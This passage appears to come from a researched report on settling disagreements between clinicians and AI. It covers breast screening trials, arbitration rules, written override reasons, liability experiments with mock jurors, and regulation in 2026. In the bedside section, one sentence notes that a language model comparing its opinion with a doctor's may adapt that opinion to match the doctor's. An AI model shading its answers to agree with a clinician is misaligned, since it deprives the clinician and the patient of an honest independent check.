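The results for consensus and arbitration depend heavily on the reviewers. If an arbitrator always sides with the radiologist, the department misses both cancers that only the AI caught. It then misses three cancers in total, the same number as without AI, and has paid for 78 extra readings. The results for the defined range depend on the accuracy of the AI's lowest scores. If those 600 mammograms included even one cancer that the radiologist would have caught, the rule would lose its advantage in cancers found.

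### Replacing one of two radiologists

The ScreenTrustCAD study tested the second of these rules on real patients at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm. Two radiologists there normally read each mammogram without seeing each other's answers. If either flags it, two radiologists hold a consensus discussion and decide whether to recall the woman. The study (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*) kept this procedure and added the AI as a third independent reader for 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to a consensus discussion, where the radiologists could see the AI's score and the areas it had outlined.

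Every woman had all three readings, so the researchers could work out what would have happened under different combinations:

| Initial readers | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing the second radiologist with AI led to 21% more flags but 4% fewer recalls. The 1,030 mammograms that only the second radiologist flagged led to 160 recalls and eight cancer diagnoses, while the 1,898 that only the AI flagged led to 87 recalls and 19 cancer diagnoses. Recalls fell because the consensus discussion dismissed more than 95% of the flags raised only by the AI, compared with about 84% of those raised only by the second radiologist.

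Those dismissals kept recalls down, but they may have been too frequent. Among the women recalled only because of the AI, 22% had cancer, compared with 5% of those recalled only because of the second radiologist. The higher yield suggests that the panels demanded stronger evidence when only the AI had flagged a woman. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that panels leaned towards not recalling these women because they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. Women who were not recalled had no further tests, so the study can't show how many cancers the panels dismissed.

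Panels might decide differently in routine use, because only one radiologist has cleared the mammogram when the AI alone flags it. But the pattern held after the hospital replaced one of the two radiologists reading each mammogram with AI in 2023. According to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024), the share of examinations flagged rose from 7.4% to 8.7%, while the share recalled fell from 2.8% to 2.5%. Cancer detection barely changed, from 5.7 per 1,000 examinations (93 in 16,217) to 5.8 (154 in 26,629). The article prints rates of 4.8 and 5.5, which do not match its counts. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

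The same rule can miss more cancers if the AI is less accurate. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, a cohort study from an Australian screening programme, evaluated an AI with about the same sensitivity as radiologists but a specificity of 81%, compared with their 97%. With the AI in place of one radiologist and arbitration of disagreements, recalls fell from 3.38% to 3.14%, but cancer detection also fell, from 6.97 to 6.37 per 1,000. A department therefore needs to know its cancer detection rate to judge whether a fall in recalls is an improvement.

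### When arbitrators overrule the AI

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied arbitration in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using past mammograms from 50,000 women at two NHS centres. Long-term follow-up showed which women had later developed cancer. Twenty-two readers arbitrated 8,732 cases using their normal procedure, though their decisions could not affect the patients. After arbitration, one human reader plus AI was no worse than two human readers on sensitivity or specificity, within a margin of 5%.

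The abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reproduces, adds that arbitration removed false alarms but also overruled the AI on some cancers that surfaced later. Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* calls for research on building specialists' trust in AI. (Several of Warren's co-authors work at Google.) But arbitrators who trusted the AI more would presumably also let through more false alarms. A department could instead try showing the arbitrator the suspicious area without revealing whether a person or the AI flagged it. Nobody has tested whether this would catch the cancers that arbitrators now dismiss.

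Arbitration also uses some of the time that AI saves. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion NHS study, calculated that replacing one historical reader with AI would reduce readings before arbitration by 46.4% but increase arbitration readings by 60.3%. Counting one arbitration reading as five ordinary ones, the study put the fall in total reader time at 32.1%. The saving may not reach the staff who need it, because in some services radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitration.

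### One reader or two

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Researchers randomised nearly 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, set out the steps:

1. The AI gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
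2. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 go to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 go to two.
3. The radiologist sees the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marks suspicious areas, but the radiologist reads the images without the marks before turning them on.
4. If there is a second radiologist, they can see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region.
5. The radiologists clear the woman, recall her or refer the case to a consensus meeting.

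In this system, the radiologists decide whether to recall a woman, even if the AI gave her mammogram a score of 10. The closest exception was an instruction to recall women with scores in the highest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women with these scores. Of those 189, 136 had cancer, more than half of all the cancers found in the AI group at that stage.

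The interim results covered about 40,000 women in each group. Radiologists made 46,345 readings with AI, 44% fewer than the 83,231 they made without it. They found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with standard double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screening and the next scheduled round. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76. That is 12% fewer with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more.

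MASAI deliberately showed radiologists the AI score, unlike protocols that hide the AI output. Lång and colleagues expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms and a high score to make them less likely to miss cancers. False positives did not increase, so they saw no sign of harmful automation bias. However, over-trust would also cause radiologists to miss cancers in low-scoring examinations, which the false positive rate doesn't measure. The interval cancer result is more reassuring on this point, though it combines examinations with all scores. The trial tested the scores, the marks and the second reader together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the benefit.

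Radiologists found very few cancers in most of the remaining readings. In the interim results, 30,464 women had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found cancer in six of them, or about one cancer for every 5,000 readings.

### A safety net after the first reading

In the German decision-referral design, the AI gives an assessment only when its confidence is high. The software sets two thresholds, tags examinations below the lower one as normal, and treats those above the upper one as highly suspicious. It refers the rest to the radiologist without an assessment.

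*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used past mammograms to simulate a design in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and the radiologist decides the others. On data from two sites that had not supplied training images, the AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. The combination had a sensitivity 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist's and a specificity 1.0 point higher. A protocol can therefore be justified in giving an AI the final decision on some cases even if the AI is less accurate overall. The software's maker, Vara, funded the study, and the simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer.

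*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied AI software at 12 German sites where two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software tagged some mammograms as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag in the worklist. When the software found a mammogram suspicious, it hid the result until the radiologist had read the mammogram. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious, an alert called the safety net showed the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion. For suspicious results, the radiologist therefore judges first and is interrupted only when the AI strongly disagrees.

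Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the AI scored 3,959 examinations as highly suspicious. Radiologists saw an alert for 2,233 of these and accepted 1,077, a little under half. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some. The outcomes of the 1,156 rejected alerts will become clear only with follow-up.

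After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it mainly for examinations already tagged as normal. The researchers corrected for this, but the result is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. Some of the extra cancers detected were confined to the milk ducts, and not all of these would have caused harm.

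Radiologists also overrode the "normal" tag, sending 8,032 tagged examinations to consensus and recalling 1,905 of the women, of whom 20 had cancer. If the AI's answer had been final for these examinations, about 95 women would have avoided a recall for every cancer missed. The researchers modelled this rule and estimated that recalls would be 15% lower than without AI, while cancer detection would still be 16.7% higher. The screening programme should decide whether sparing 95 women a recall justifies missing one cancer. The calculation leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

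Local thresholds need checking because their results can differ from what their designers intended. MASAI's software was designed to give about a tenth of examinations a score of 10, but only 7% of women in the interim analysis had one. ScreenTrustCAD used older mammograms to set a threshold meant to find 2% more cancers than two radiologists would, and the study found 4% more. Thresholds also need to suit the staff available. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, the AI sent extra cases to arbitration after ordinary double reading. It flagged 11.2% of cases in the extended pilot, so the site raised the threshold before live use to suit its workload, and the share fell to 7.4%. Over all phases, the extra reviews found 24 more cancers and led to 70 more recalls.

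These studies do not show which rule is best. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, combined the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study but advised against using the combined result because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

### Choosing a rule by accuracy and type of error

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) propose a framework for choosing among four ways of dividing the work between clinicians and AI. The choice depends on whether the clinician or the AI is more accurate and whether they make different errors.

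A rule for settling disagreements can raise accuracy only if the clinician and the AI make different errors. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 32% of cases and are both wrong on only 4%, so a rule that settled every disagreement correctly would reach 96% accuracy. If they always make the same errors, they never disagree, and accuracy stays at 80%.

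If the AI is right 95% of the time and the clinician is also wrong in every case the AI gets wrong, then the AI is right whenever they disagree, and overruling it can only do harm. If the clinician gets some of those cases right, there is a reason to keep the clinician involved, but mainly for cases of that kind.

Good evidence shows that clinicians and AI often make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes simulations using more than 40,000 diagnoses. Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians, but humans often knew the answer when the AI failed, and groups combining the two were the most accurate. ScreenTrustCAD found the same pattern in live care, where the AI and the two radiologists caught similar numbers of cancers but each caught some that the other missed.

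According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues the opposite, that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also outperforms the two together. That fits the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where AI advice did not improve radiologists' average performance. It fits the breast screening results less well, perhaps because those systems gave the decision to a second person or showed the AI's answer only in selected cases.

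Zwaan and colleagues also object to treating all AI advice with the same suspicion. The German results support them. When radiologists overrode a "normal" tag, they found cancer in about 1% of the women recalled, compared with 38% when they accepted a safety-net alert. A radiologist who was equally suspicious of both would waste effort on the "normal" tags and miss cancers flagged by the alerts. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (2026) similarly reports that radiologists raised many false alarms on the cases that the AI most confidently rated as low risk.

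But some scepticism is useful. In ScreenTrustCAD, the panels kept recalls down by dismissing most of the cases that only the AI had flagged. In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, unmarked mammograms misled experienced readers, and Qazi and colleagues found that even doctors trained in AI followed errors planted in the AI's advice. The objection therefore holds against uniform scepticism, provided that the department knows where its AI goes wrong. A department with a new product and no local results doesn't know this yet, and checking everything for a while is a reasonable way to find out.

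The framework also works better when applied to each type of case than to a whole product. Leibig's AI was less accurate than radiologists overall, so a single comparison would have meant siding with the radiologist in every case and losing the benefit of the AI's confident answers.

### A lone clinician at the bedside

Screening programs have several advantages that doctors on a ward lack. Screening involves one yes-or-no question, a second reader is already on staff, and the decision can wait. Recalling the patient is also a fairly safe response to doubt, though it causes worry and can lead to a needless biopsy. In the head CT case, neither giving t-PA nor withholding it is a safe default, because either can do serious harm if it is the wrong choice.

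Arbitration can still work in emergency radiology because disagreements are fairly rare. In the study of emergency head CTs from 18 hospitals, they occurred on about one scan in 30, so a hospital that does 60 head CTs a day would need about two arbitrations a day. The difficulty is finding an arbitrator at night or on weekends.

The third opinion also has to be good, and it was not good for the ECGs in the simulations by Cabitza and colleagues. A language model that compares its own opinion with the doctor's cannot replace a third opinion, because it produced one of the two being compared and may have adapted it to the doctor's.

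The safety net should carry over better than arbitration because it needs only one clinician. A sepsis or drug-safety tool could show nothing while the doctor makes a plan, then interrupt only if a high-confidence result conflicts with that plan. It would still need thresholds based on local cases with confirmed outcomes. Screening programmes collect thousands of such cases, but for many treatment decisions nobody learns what would have happened under the other plan. There is also no evidence from live use that such a safety net improves treatment decisions.

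The rule that the AI prevails is the hardest to transfer to bedside care. A doctor who has examined the patient may know something that is missing from the AI's input, such as that the patient stopped taking a medicine yesterday. After a disagreement, the doctor should therefore first check whether the input included the relevant facts. If it didn't, the disagreement is little help in judging which of them is right.

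If the clinician and the AI have the same facts, another test may settle the disagreement. In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, a small study of past scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed on the stage of the tumour in 35 cases and were right in 33. The researchers suggest reviewing the scan or ordering an MRI when the two disagree, but they did not test whether this would improve care.

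When there is no time for another test, the protocol should specify whom to call, how long to wait and who decides if nobody answers. For the head CT, the radiologist might call the on-call neuroradiologist and tell the stroke team at once that the scan is in dispute. If the neuroradiologist does not reply within five minutes, the radiologist and the stroke doctor would decide together whether to give t-PA.

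## Writing down reasons, and what the record is used for

After settling a disagreement with the AI, the clinician has to record it, and hospitals want that record for three purposes. Having to write a reason may lead clinicians to reconsider the decision if they can't think of a good one. The record also informs other people, such as the next doctor on the ward or an auditor counting errors. Years later, it may help defend the decision against a complaint or lawsuit.

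These purposes can conflict. An auditor would like a frank note such as "unsure, went with the flag", but a defence lawyer would rather it weren't in the file. The evidence is also uneven. Trials with real patients show that requiring doctors to give reasons can change what they prescribe, but the finished trials didn't involve AI. The experiments on AI records used stored images or imaginary lawsuits.

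### What an entry needs

For the head CT case, a useful entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement, with the time | No bleed, fairly sure, 02:14 | Radiologist |
| AI output, and when it became visible | Flag on the left side, 02:15 | Software |
| Software version and threshold | Version 3.2, standard threshold | Software |
| Final decision, with the time | No bleed, 02:19 | Radiologist |
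| Reason for any difference | Bright spot is calcification, unchanged since last year's scan | Radiologist |
| Action still to come | Neuroradiologist to re-read by 02:30 | Radiologist |

The version matters because an update can change how often the AI is right. The time the output became visible shows whether the first judgement was independent. If the protocol doesn't require a first judgement, that field stays empty.

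The form should not ask clinicians whether they agreed with the AI, because software can compare two stored answers more reliably. *Assessing the decision quality of artificial intelligence and oncologists of different experience* classified 1,265 disagreements between physicians and a breast cancer treatment system. In 21.9% of them, the physician had misjudged whether the two decisions matched. In another 10.0%, the physician had misread or overlooked important information about the disease, and the rest were differences over treatment strategy. An auditor would want to separate these causes, since an overlooked test result and a different view of chemotherapy need different responses.

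### Reasons that colleagues can read

The strongest evidence that written reasons change behaviour comes from antibiotic prescribing. Meeker and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, randomised 47 practices with 248 clinicians. The target was antibiotics for colds, acute bronchitis and flu, which usually do patients no good. One of the three measures they tested was "accountable justification", and Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, describe how it worked:

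1. The clinician ordered an antibiotic and entered one of the listed diagnoses.
2. An alert summarised the guideline for that diagnosis.
3. A clinician who still wanted to prescribe ticked a box and typed a reason. The alert offered no ready-made reasons.
4. The software put the reason in the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it.
5. If the clinician typed nothing, the software inserted "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If the clinician cancelled the order, it inserted nothing.

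The alert stayed silent for patients with certain other illnesses, to whom the guideline might not apply.

Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing in the practices with this prompt fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits. Most of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because prescribing also dropped steeply in the control practices. The prompt accounts for the remaining 7.0 percentage points, which is still a large effect for one text box.

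The raw fall can be misleading. In a smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the rate fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across all participants, but the researchers found no significant link between the fall and any of the three measures. Everyone had completed a training module, and clinicians who know that researchers are counting their prescriptions may prescribe less regardless of what appears on the screen. With only about 3,100 visits in the intervention year, the pilot could also have missed a real effect.

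Persell, Friedberg and colleagues give several reasons why the prompt should work. Clinicians learn from the alert that prescribing breaks a professional norm, their peers can see the reason they enter, and not prescribing is easier because it requires no typing. The trial tested these mechanisms together, so it can't show how much the writing contributed. The default text probably matters to peer scrutiny, since without it a clinician could avoid that scrutiny by leaving the box empty.

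Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, tried a similar prompt on two kinds of testing. They randomised 60 primary care practices with 371 clinicians. One alert appeared when a clinician ordered a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test, which screens for prostate cancer, for a man aged 76 or over, and another when a clinician ordered a urine test for a woman aged 65 or over. Clinicians who went ahead were asked to give a reason, which appeared in the chart under the heading "Testing Justification". If they gave none, the chart showed "No justification given".

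After 18 months, PSA testing was 8.7 tests per 100 patients a year lower than the control trend would predict, and urine testing without a specific reason was 5.5 lower. The PSA result came almost entirely from a rise of 8.2 in the control group, while the rate among clinicians who saw the alerts barely changed. A third alert, about overtreating diabetes, had no prompt for a reason and had a much smaller effect, 1.4 per 100. The written reasons may not explain this gap, because changing a patient's long-standing diabetes drugs is a different kind of decision from skipping a test. All three alerts also warned of harms and appealed to professional norms.

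Persell, Petito and colleagues counted a urine test as unnecessary if the record contained no diagnostic code that could explain it. If the alert reminded a clinician to enter a code, the figure would therefore have improved even if the clinician ordered just as many tests. They acknowledge that their data can't fully separate overtesting from poor documentation. Any hospital auditing its own records will have the same problem.

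### Asking for reasons in one direction

In the antibiotic trial, the guideline was almost always right, so it made sense to require a reason only from clinicians who departed from it. An AI that reads head CTs is wrong far more often. If radiologists must explain overruling the AI's flag but can accept it with one click, accepting is easier whether or not there is a bleed. Requiring a reason, which cut needless antibiotics in the trial, could then increase automation bias.

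A fairer rule would require a reason whenever the final decision differs from either the AI output or the radiologist's first judgement. A radiologist who overrules the flag would write what the bright spot is, and one who switches to "bleed" would write what they saw on the second look. "AI flagged it" would not count as a reason. This rule only works if the radiologist records a first judgement, and no trial has compared it with the one-sided rule.

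One trial combines machine learning with requests for reasons, though its results are not expected until mid-2027. Gellad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, describe a model that flags primary care patients at elevated risk of an opioid overdose. They randomised practices to usual care, the flag alone, or the flag with prompts. In the third group, doctors are asked for a brief rationale when they start an opioid, order a high dose or combine an opioid with a benzodiazepine (a sedative) for a flagged patient. If they dismiss the request, it returns at the next eligible visit, but entering a reason stops it for three months.

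The trial uses real patients and can test whether the prompts add anything to the risk flag. But the same group also sees a prompt to prescribe naloxone, which reverses overdoses. The researchers planned the trial assuming that the share of patients with naloxone would rise from 12% to 20.7%, while the share not on a high opioid dose would rise only from 90% to 92.7%. The main outcome adds up three prescribing measures, so a good score could come mostly from the naloxone prompt. The separate results for opioid doses and drug combinations would be more useful for judging the effect of written reasons.

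### After the prompts stop

The effect of required reasons faded within a year of their removal. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports the follow-up by Linder and colleagues (2017), who tracked the clinicians from Meeker's trial for 12 months after all the measures ended:

| Group | Inappropriate prescribing when the measures ended | One year later |
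|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Suggested alternatives to antibiotics | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Peer comparison by email | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The clinicians who had been required to give reasons no longer differed significantly from the controls, but those who had received emails comparing them with the best performers still did. Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when a prompt disappeared from the screen, while the emails may have made careful prescribing part of their self-image.

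In the later testing trial, PSA testing rose again in the year after the alerts stopped, but urine testing stayed lower, according to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025). The researchers advise leaving such alerts in place, or showing them less often to avoid fatigue. A hospital that requires reasons for overriding AI should likewise expect to keep the requirement, rather than use it only for training in the first few months.

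Peer comparison is worth adding because it uses records the hospital already has. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, a trial in patients with acute pain who had not recently taken opioids, also found that comparing clinicians with their peers reduced the odds that they prescribed an opioid at the first visit. For AI advice, the comparison would need to measure how often clinicians decide correctly, because telling radiologists that they override the AI more than their colleagues do would only teach them to agree with it.

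### What clinicians write when they override an alert

A written reason is useful to a colleague or an auditor only if it is true and informative. Studies of drug alerts, which warn prescribers about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations, show how often reasons fall short. These studies were done in live care and mostly concern simple rules, not AI. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 of them. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The most common reasons were "will monitor" and "patient has tolerated this before".

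When a clinician overrides an alert and gives "will monitor" as the reason, an auditor can check whether the monitoring happened. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, did this for drug-interaction alerts in 36 primary care practices. They reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 338 of them appropriate. In 121 of those, the clinician had chosen "will monitor as recommended", but the patient's chart showed monitoring in only 43. Clinicians who chose "will adjust dose" followed through more often, in 21 of 35 cases. Because the sample included only the most frequent overriders, these rates are probably lower than they would be for all clinicians.

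In many of the other cases, the override was reasonable, but its safety depended on a blood test that nobody ordered. A protocol could prevent this by combining the reason and the action in one step, so that choosing "will monitor" opens the order for the test.

A clinician who leaves the explanation blank is not necessarily careless. Clinicians in that sample chose "other" without explaining it in 80 of the 496 overrides, but the researchers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of those 80. Most often, the patient had already been prescribed both drugs together. The clinician may have known why the alert was irrelevant and seen no point in typing it.

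When alerts come in very large numbers, the reasons doctors record for overriding them become almost worthless. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, analysed 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals, where doctors had to pick a reason from a menu and could add text. They picked "no overridden reason selected" in 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override", which only repeats that the physician overrode the alert, in another 43.4%, for a total of 81%. Doctors typed something in fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC".

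But two pharmacists who reviewed 307 of the overridden alerts judged 79% of the overrides appropriate. The doctors mostly made good decisions but documented them badly, which is understandable when inpatient orders set off more than three alerts per prescription. A hospital that wants useful reasons for overriding AI will have to ask for them rarely, perhaps only for high-risk disagreements.

Menus also cause problems. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found options that passed responsibility to someone else, although other users often can't see the reason selected. A doctor who selects "pharmacist will check" may believe that the pharmacist will be told. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) shows how a menu can also turn an override into a postponement. When an alert concerned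 high blood pressure in kidney disease, the two most common choices were "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" and "will review chart". Users had to use the free-text box to say that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug or that they disagreed with the recommendation. A menu for AI advice should at least distinguish "I think the AI is wrong", "the AI lacked a fact that I have" and "the AI may be right but the patient declined".

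Free-text comments can also help find broken software, which menus can't do. In *Cranky comments*, researchers searched override comments for signs of irritation and other clues, and found malfunctions in 26% of the alert rules active in their system, which they consider a lower bound. Even a simple list of cranky words was a practical way to find bad alerts, so a small hospital could do this without special software. If an AI started to misread images from a new scanner, the first sign might be a run of annoyed comments, so someone has to read them.

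### When the AI result stays in the patient's file

Clinicians might also decide differently if they know the AI's answer will stay on file. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested this with six radiologists and 90 stored chest X-rays, half of them showing lung cancer. The radiologists read the same X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they believed they were testing different AI products, but the researchers had invented the results and deliberately made 12 of the 90 wrong.

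In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI results would be kept in the patient's file, and in another that they would be deleted. The AI's answers were identical in both. Only the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results are in this table:

| | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered a scan for a healthy patient (8 X-rays) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed a cancer (4 X-rays) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

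The radiologists had significantly more false positives when they thought the result would be kept (p = 0.03). They also missed more cancers, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues conclude that radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when there will be a record of it, presumably because agreeing seems safer if a lawsuit follows.

This evidence is weak. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story, which left five. Each read eight X-rays, for a total of 40 readings, so a difference of 5.5 points is roughly two readings. Seeing the wrong AI result hurt the radiologists' accuracy much more than having that result kept in the file. The radiologists also knew that no real patient or lawyer would see the file, which could have made the effect of keeping it smaller than it would be in practice.

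Deleting the AI output would be a poor remedy because an auditor could no longer find the disagreements, and a radiologist who had rightly overruled a bad flag would lose the proof. Drawing a box around the suspicious area may be a better remedy. Missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% when the result was kept and a box was shown, though that session always came last, after the radiologists had already read the X-rays three times.

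If the effect is real, it limits how much a written reason can help patients. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues said they would follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even when they doubted it. Requiring an explanation gives such radiologists another motive to agree with the AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on both the X-ray study and the juror research, says that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests.

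### How mock jurors judged a missed finding

Experiments with mock jurors give some support to radiologists' fear of the record. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a 2025 experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers varied what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate.

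In the brain bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI. The share was half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters when the AI had caught it. The radiologist missed the bleed each time, so the mistake was harder to defend when the AI had been right.

Telling participants the AI's error rates changed these judgements. In one scenario, both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed. When some participants were also told the AI's false omission rate (the share of scans it calls clear that do contain a bleed), the proportion siding with the patient fell from a half to a third. In an AJMC interview, *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), lead researcher Michael Bernstein says that knowing how often the AI erred also made people more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly contradicted it. He suspects that people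 otherwise believe AI is more accurate than it is.

In the audit by Pettet and colleagues, 42% of flags were wrong, and 1.4% of the scans without a flag contained a bleed. A department can calculate such rates only if it has kept AI outputs and later confirmed the diagnoses. A radiologist who could show that four in ten flags were false could better explain why they ignored one, and local figures would be more convincing than the supplier's.

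The order of reading also affected jurors' judgments. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* used the head CT case with 282 mock jurors and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided against the radiologist. When the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The difference is almost 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 33).

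More than half still blamed the radiologist who had read the scan twice. That is close to the 56% who blamed a radiologist working without AI in the 2025 experiment, so the extra reading may do little more than cancel the penalty for contradicting the AI. The experiment can't show whether the independent first opinion impressed jurors or just the second look. It also doesn't show whether reading first prevents errors. Bernstein told AJMC that each practice must weigh the lower liability against the longer reading time.

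These are reactions to vignettes, not verdicts. The participants did not hear witnesses or opposing experts, and as Penn State notes, most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. All the scenarios involved missed disease. A patient harmed by needless treatment after a radiologist accepted a false positive from the AI might get as much sympathy, but the experiments did not test this. They also did not vary whether the radiologist had written down a reason for overruling the AI. A note such as "calcification, unchanged since last year" would probably help the radiologist and a blank field would not, but this is a guess.

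The 2026 experiment supports keeping a time-stamped first reading, because a radiologist who read the scan twice has to be able to prove it. But the same entry can also count against the radiologist. If they wrote "bleed" at 02:14 and "no bleed" at 02:19 after the AI cleared the scan, the file shows that they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one.

### Duties to review and document in December 2026

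The main laws on AI in medicine deal more with human review than with written reasons. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has the most detailed rules. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, and to disregard or reverse it. Article 26 covers organisations that use such systems, so a hospital would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the maker's instructions, monitor how the system works, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

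AI software counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a medical device that needs assessment by an outside body. The 2024 text applies the high-risk rules to these products from 2 August 2027, and EU lawmakers have backed postponing this to 2 August 2028. Either way, the duties do not yet bind a hospital that uses such a device in December 2026. They also do not require a clinician to explain each override. An automatic log may show that the AI flagged a scan at 02:15 without showing why the radiologist disagreed.

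In the United States, FDA's 2026 guidance on clinical decision support is aimed at software makers. To qualify for the legal exclusion from device regulation, software must, among other things, let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so the head CT tool is a device no matter how well its output is explained. The guidance is not binding, and it doesn't cover what doctors should put in the patient's record.

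Some states do address clinicians directly. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review all records created with it to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use it. California's Assembly Bill 3030 requires a disclaimer on messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. A clinic that relies on this exception would be wise to record who reviewed each message. A 2025 Illinois law on psychotherapy bars therapists from letting AI produce treatment plans without a licensed professional's review and approval.

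None of these state laws specifies what a reviewer should write after disagreeing with the AI. A signature might satisfy them, though an auditor would learn very little from it.

Professional guidance goes further on monitoring, but it is mostly voluntary. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends governance policies, continuing quality checks and confidential reporting of safety events, but did not create a new accreditation standard. The Royal College of Radiologists' call to track disagreements and ECRI's advice to document the use of AI come closer to an override record, but both are only recommendations.

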